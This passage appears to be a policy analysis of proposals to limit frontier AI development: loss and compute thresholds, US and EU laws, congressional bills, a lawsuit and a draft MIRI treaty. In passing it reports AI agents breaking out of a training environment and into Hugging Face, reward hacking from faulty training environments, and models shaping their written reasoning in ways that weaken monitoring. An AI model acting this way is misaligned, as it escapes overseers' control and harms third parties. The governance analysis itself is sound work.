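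Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The internal model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop that would have taken 16 months at the old rate and takes about ten weeks at the new one. The exact speed-up is uncertain, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

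On 30 November, Altman and Brockman based a proposal on the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman added that they could also rise as people became more capable, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

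Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. OpenAI does explain that it wants rivals to join because pausing alone put it at a disadvantage. In September the company temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models because one of its agents had broken out of a training environment, and it says this had "a real competitive cost".

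Another problem is that the limits are supposed to be relative to human ability, but a loss of 0.73 doesn't show which human abilities a model exceeds. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, who observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Developers might have to take small steps from a model they already understood, for instance by lowering the loss by 0.03 and studying the result before going further.

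### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

The main one is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

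| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A cap at about that level would hardly have held OpenAI back during those years.

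Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one, and estimated how ability changed with perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or web text. So a cap might at most halve the pace of progress, and would probably slow it less in practice, since companies would move people and chips to post-training.

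It is unclear whether this applies to the leading closed models. Their pretraining has improved unusually fast in 2026, so a cap might reduce their progress by more than Ivanov's figure. Halving the pace would still be a much larger slowdown than any the companies have yet made alone.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model's numbers towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could skip some of that, train the model for additional goals besides predicting text, or let the test text differ in format from the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise.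 Customers wouldn't notice a worse pretraining loss, because that isn't what they pay for. By contrast, a company could lower its score on tests of the finished model only by selling a worse product or lying.

This problem is serious if companies apply the limit to themselves, but less so if embedded evaluators can see how the company trained the model. The evaluators might notice an odd change in the last stage of pretraining, though they would have trouble proving that the company made it to evade the limit.

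Finally, Kaplan worries that if pretraining were capped, companies would put smaller models, pretrained with less computation, through much more reinforcement learning, perhaps slipping ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), and a mistake in one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

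He supports this with an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest pretrained model to the largest. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan admits that the model with the best score, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would in ordinary use.

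OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretraining lets models do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and a cap on pretraining alone makes sense only if the danger OpenAI describes is the greater one.

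Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure general ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. Embedded evaluators would test the company's unreleased models. This is important because a limit that applied only at release would not cover those models. By November, Anthropic had an internal model with an index score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

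### How a compute threshold loses its effect

Kaplan thinks total training computation is a much worse measure of ability than loss. The 2026 Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them with far less, include some that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have banned xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, but allowed these stronger models. He even thinks a developer might keep every run below 10^26 FLOP and still stay at the frontier, with no restriction on the pace of its research. Computing power would still be perhaps the most important resource, because companies need it for experiments and generating training data as well as the final run.

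The cause is algorithmic progress. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by g each year, the number of months until it needs only a tenth as much is

12 / log₁₀(g).

Ho and co-authors estimated in 2025 that g is about six. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to sixty. The table applies these rates to the earlier figure of 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per H100 in 100 days.

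| Yearly improvement | 10^25 FLOP falls to 10^24 | 10^26 FLOP falls to what 10,000 H100s can do in 100 days | 10^25 FLOP falls to what one H100 can do in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 25 months | 12 months | 7 years |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 7 months | 4½ years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 3 months | 2 years |

The third column matters for detection because a site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can probably find. The last column extrapolates the trend a long way, and nobody knows whether methods can improve that much. But Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

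A regulator could lower the threshold every year to compensate for better training methods, but it would have to guess how fast they would improve. If it cut the threshold threefold in a year when methods improved sixtyfold, developers could do the equivalent of 20 times as much training as before. A lower threshold also catches more harmless models and requires monitors to watch smaller groups of chips.

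### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. He considers a ban on training above a threshold, with AI chips gathered in monitored data centres. Ordinary use of existing models would continue.

He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and it is hard to take back a method that researchers around the world already know. He therefore thinks a slowdown lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research into more capable AI. Governments might regularly interview researchers about their work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a secret programme that recruited several of them might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a state might refuse to open its classified laboratories. Monitoring human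 researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

Models can also become more capable by spending more computation on each answer. Barnett also classes this *inference scaling* as almost irreversible, because a training threshold does not cover it and monitors might have to watch inference too. But if dangerous capabilities required a great deal of inference computation, only large clusters could reach them, and monitors would already be watching those. Spreading training over many small sites could also weaken a threshold, and he thinks that would be difficult to reverse.

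Barnett wants restrictions to apply before training because a finished model is much harder to control. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training leaves copies on many chips, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

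His recommendations are meant to keep the option of restraint open without requiring a halt now:

- Governments should find out where existing chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location in order to work.
- They should limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.
- Export controls on chipmaking equipment should keep production concentrated in a few places.
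- Governments should pay for research on monitoring that can withstand a hostile state.
- Developers should have to report their models' capabilities, their chips and any incidents, with protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors.
- The United States and China should start sharing information about AI development.

Barnett argues for doing this early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a reasonable argument for the reporting rules, which would be useful even if governments never restrained anything. The limit on chip sales is harder to justify by uncertainty alone, because it would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few cloud firms to prepare for a restriction that governments may never impose.

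### Computation, perplexity, test scores and time

| What the rule limits | Known before training? | Can an outsider check it? | How a developer could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Yes, approximately | Partly from chips and power, better with training records | Use better methods, or shift work to a stage the rule doesn't count |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | With the pretrained model and an agreed text | Make the pretrained model look worse, at little cost |
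| Test scores | No | With access to the finished model, including unreleased ones | Weaken the model for the test, or misreport the score |
| Elapsed time | Yes, the rule sets the wait | With records of when training ended and how the company used the model | Dispute when a run ended or which models count as new |

Test scores come closest to measuring what people are worried about, but they are available only after a model has been trained. If the model exceeds the limit, it already exists, which raises Barnett's problem of proving that it has been deleted. Individual tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93%, and the exam no longer separates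 a strong model from a much stronger one. An index such as Kaplan's can add harder tests over time, but the parties to an agreement would have to accept each change.

A waiting period avoids the question of how to measure ability and, unlike a compute threshold, restricts developers more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each new model and all progress stops during a 60-day wait. The cycle then takes one and a half times as long. If AI shortens development to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would still make progress using older models during the wait. A wait also doesn't limit the size of each step, so a company could take fewer, larger ones. That is hardly worth the trouble with a wait as short as Anthropic's 14 days, but it might be with a wait of several months.

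When the parties distrust each other, the access a measurement requires could matter more than its accuracy. Companies that already admit embedded evaluators could let them measure loss, run tests and read training records. A rival government is unlikely to get such access to a frontier model, and computation is the only one of the four quantities it could estimate without that access.

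## National law: from reporting large training runs to forbidding them

Governments already use training computation in their laws, mostly to decide which developers must report on their safety work. None of the American or European laws forbids a training run because of its size. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, and the strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would imprison people for building the most capable systems.

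### Laws that require reports

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training run above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second.

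The government could have used the cluster reports to spot signs of an unreported run, but a cluster too small to be reported could still train a model above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the H100's 8-bit rate, the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second takes about 50,000 chips, while 29,000 are enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, so most of its training probably took place while the order still applied.

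Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers book chips well before a large run, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. It can also demand documents, run its own tests, and order the provider to withdraw a model covered by these duties from the European market.

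But the Commission cannot order a company in California to stop training, and it has no register of chips that would expose an unreported run. Some of the duties are also vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents that companies must report, but says so only in non-binding guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

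American states took up the subject after the federal government dropped it. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the states then turned from liability towards transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any post-training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees are the state's best chance of learning about an undisclosed run.

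New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. She agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office to oversee them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or lost property, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to escape controls.

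| | Trigger | Main disclosures | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Training plans, security, test results | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, technical documents, incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, but can remove a model from the market |
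| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes. The American thresholds may also miss the models that matter most. California's duties for frontier models would not cover the many Claude models of 2026 that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, although Anthropic would still have to comply for any larger model. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

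There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and no regulator appears to have announced a fine under either the European or the Californian rules by early December. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had read its framework correctly. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework because SB 53 mostly leaves companies to write the rules they must follow.

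### What Washington can already stop

The federal government has stopped models without a law written for the purpose. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes the Trump administration's current approach as effectively requiring approval before release. It adds that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, one of the four layers in the September accord.

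So a ban on release would have some precedent. But an administration that relies on improvised powers can stop using them, and companies know less in advance about what they must prove. A court might also find that an export statute does not cover a model that an American company runs for American customers.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A kill switch would not slow development by itself, because it only works on models that already exist and that the company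 still controls.

### The bills before Congress

Proposals in Congress have become stricter during 2026. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

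*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July version, says that version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill still let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer that needs no approval can release a model before an official suspends it.

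The group also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that neither her new version nor the two other main bills would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations of advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues find the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

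The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating pace. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

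The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again, for example, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage even though nobody at the company had told them to. That gives developers a reason to be careful without anyone choosing a threshold. Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A developer worth $500 billion has no more to lose from a disaster costing $5 trillion than from one costing $500 billion.

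Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would set up a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A 2025 bill with a similar purpose, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

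*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning dissolution. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

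The law's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already fit that description, in which case the agency would have to supervise their destruction, but a defendant could name many tasks at which those models fail. The summary doesn't specify which systems count as "advanced AI" for the pause.

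| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Effect on training | Effect on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Trahan after its introduction in July | Government could suspend development, in the July version | Government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Regulator could limit the growth of capabilities | Government could block dangerous models |
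| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Licence applies at release | Approval needed first |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled in September | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on other advanced AI | Approval needed after the pause |

### Forbidding training and forbidding release

A ban on release is easier to design than a ban on training. Officials can test the finished model instead of predicting its abilities from the computation used to train it. A company can hardly sell a forbidden model to millions of customers in secret. It can also fix the model and apply again.

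A release licence applies only after the model exists, so the developer can still use the model internally for AI research. Its researchers can use it to start on the next model while officials review this one, so the review slows research only if the rule also forbids internal use. A release licence may even widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about, though it would also reduce the revenue that pays for later training runs.

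An unreleased model can also do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The weights can also be stolen, and as Barnett points out, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

A ban on training prevents all of this, but officials have to decide before they know what the model can do. A FLOP threshold will forbid some harmless models and, as methods improve, allow some dangerous ones. A compromise would be to require a licence to begin training. The developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce, and inspectors could halt the run if tests during training gave worse results than expected. Amodei's proposed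 law would also let the government block training, internal use or release.

### The suit by Public Citizen

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had signed the letter to the Senate, joined other nonprofits in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

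California's main statute on the subject forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts, and it is broad enough to reach conduct that no other statute forbids. Private parties can obtain an order to stop a practice, though not damages, and that remedy suits the plaintiffs. The defendants would also be in the awkward position of explaining why a judge should not believe their own chief executives' warnings.

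The plaintiffs still face obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a medical association could meet that test by showing it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the nonprofits could argue something similar. It will be harder to persuade a judge to set national policy on AI. California courts can decline to issue an order that would require them to do a regulator's job, and here a judge would have to decide which models count as most advanced and supervise five companies' research. The companies can also point out that the state legislature considered the danger and chose to require reports.

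The court seems not to have ruled by early December. Four of the five defendants also face the antitrust suit by AI subscribers, who accuse them of agreeing to slow down. If the nonprofits' case survives long enough, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risk, even if the nonprofits eventually lose. A narrower order, such as one requiring a company to keep a specific safety promise it has advertised, is also easier to imagine than a halt.

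### Enforcing a ban at home

A government that banned training runs above a threshold could require several other parties to help enforce the ban, rather than rely on developers to report themselves.

*Cloud providers* bill customers by the hour, so they can roughly estimate how many FLOP each customer uses. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, that run would cost over $200 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $21 million. The law could require providers to identify any customer who passed a set number of chip-hours and to suspend service on the regulator's order. A customer could split the work among ten providers, so the regulator would have to add up their reports. Providers would also need to distinguish training from inference, or many ordinary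 businesses would exceed the limit. Companies such as Google that own their data centres have no outside provider to report them, so the regulator would have to put inspectors or evaluators in those centres.

*Chip sellers* could supply only licence holders and report each delivery to a national register. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included hardware monitoring and reporting in a model bill that Mowshowitz reviewed in *RTFB*, along with civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. A register would help inspectors most with new chips. Owners of existing chips would have to declare them, with penalties for any undeclared chips that inspectors later found.

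*Electricity companies* could disconnect a site that defied an order, which would work well against a known data centre unless it had its own generators. Electricity use is a poor way to find a forbidden run, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days takes only about 3 megawatts. Sanders has also proposed stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That would limit how much computing power the industry could add, but companies could still use every existing chip for training.

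*Personal liability* matters because a fine may be too small to deter a company. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a forbidden model would bring in $1 billion and the chance is 50%, the fine has to exceed $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The European fine comes closer, at up to $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue. Prison is different because managers would have to serve the sentence themselves. The law could require a named executive to certify each large run, so that nobody could blame the decision on a committee. It could also pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, as American securities law does. If sentences are very long, an engineer who has already taken part in a forbidden run may be too frightened to report it. Exempting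 people who come forward early would reduce that problem.

These measures would work much better against American companies than they do between states, because domestic inspectors can get a warrant and employees can testify without betraying their country. But a government might exempt its own military or intelligence projects.

### Constitutional challenges

Developers would probably challenge a ban under the First Amendment. Some American courts have treated computer code as speech, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information is speech. A company could argue that it creates information when it trains a model and spreads it when it publishes the model.

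The government would answer that it was regulating a dangerous activity, regardless of the model's output. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards, it can restrict conduct that is partly expressive if the restriction serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than necessary. A compute threshold fits this defence well because it applies equally to every kind of model. A licence that depends on a model's output in tests looks more like a judgement about speech, though officials could limit the tests to actions such as breaking into computers.

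A law with criminal penalties must also be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The standard "match or exceed human cognitive performance" would be vulnerable to a challenge for vagueness, especially with 20 years in prison at stake. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to defend in court, although it tracks danger less accurately. Congress could combine the two by making it a crime to exceed a fixed compute limit without a licence and letting the regulator consider abilities when it grants one.

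Owners might also demand compensation if the government destroyed their models. The Supreme Court has allowed some uncompensated destruction to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it upheld Virginia's order that owners cut down cedar trees carrying a disease that harms apple trees. Destroying a model worth billions without compensation would be much harder to defend, which is another reason to act before such a model is trained.

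The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A state ban on large training runs would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could send the work to a data centre in another state.

### Moving abroad, and writing the rules

Companies might leave the country to escape a national ban. They could open an office abroad within weeks, but they would need data centres with tens of thousands of chips, and most of the large sites that Epoch AI has catalogued are in the United States. The US government could refuse to export chips to a country that sheltered these companies, and could bar their models from the American market. Relocation is a more serious threat over several years, as other countries build data centres, and a national ban would not apply to developers who are already abroad. Amodei warns in his first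 essay, as quoted by Berkowitz, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. A purely national ban therefore makes most sense as a short measure, or as preparation for an international one.

Another danger is that the leading companies will shape the law to suit themselves. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, arguably made it legally harder than before to keep a dangerous model off the market, and might have blocked stronger laws later. The draft is evidence that Anthropic tried to influence the law, but the main bills of December are considerably stricter, so the attempt has not obviously succeeded.

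A licensing system can still favour large companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. The revenue test in the state laws spares smaller developers the heaviest duties, but it also means that a small company with a dangerous model gets less scrutiny. Even a ban could benefit the leading companies if it stopped new frontier training but left existing models on sale. They could save most of their research spending while their products stayed among the best available. Smaller rivals, training below the threshold, could catch up only as far as better methods allowed.

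### The politics

All these proposals face difficult politics. Cappelletti reports that the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that a deal seemed far off on the Senate bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were said to be negotiating.

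Supporters can point to an AI Policy Institute finding, cited by Lieu's office, that 86% of voters favour requiring a guaranteed way to shut models down. But that is the mildest of these measures, and support for it is weak evidence of support for halting development. Smaller bills may have better prospects. One, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves. This would give a later regulator some idea of what to limit, though it would not slow anyone down.

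Time is also short, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

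## A draft treaty that would ban large training runs

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an international ban in fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each. Its four authors work at MIRI, and Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in the proceedings of a 2026 conference.

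The agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which the authors think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a particular system fits the definition. This avoids the vagueness of the Sanders bill. The authors believe the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they call its numbers guesses and admit that the political will for it does not exist.

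### Two governments in charge

Scher (2025) described an earlier version of the treaty in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* That version would have created an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The November draft leaves most of the power with the United States and China. They form an Executive Council, which can admit other members and decides only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body keeps the register of chips, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director can change a limit alone, but only for 30 days. The two governments also run their own checks using their intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learns.

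With only two members, the council can act quickly, and neither government has to rely on an outside agency's word. But a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Once the council agrees, the country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft allows 20 such inspections per country each year. It borrows the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which, according to Scher, a country has no right to refuse, although no member has ever used the procedure. Copying that rule more closely would prevent either country from blocking inspections, if both governments would accept it.

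Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country. In 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the US alone, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. The first estimate now looks too high, since the Chinese company Moonshot was 93 days behind the best closed models in December 2026.

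### What developers could still train

The draft has four main rules for training:

| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP |

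For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model looks dangerous. It could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. People could keep using all existing models.

The treaty sets a separate, lower limit on post-training because of those existing models. Many took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. Without the lower limit, a developer could take a strong old model and add almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The wording may leave a loophole, because it limits each run and does not clearly add up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but counting the total would be safer.

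These limits are far stricter than anything in current law. The European threshold for extra duties is ten times higher than the draft's threshold for a ban, and California's is a hundred times higher. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have forbidden it, although its drafters don't consider such models dangerous in the relevant sense.

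MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time better methods would get more out of a run of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI admits that even this low limit is a gamble.

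The safety margin has probably shrunk already. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 achieves what took 6 × 10^24 FLOP when the draft came out, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 needed. An agreement signed now with the same limit would therefore allow new models about as good as some that the draft was meant to rule out.

### Sixteen chips

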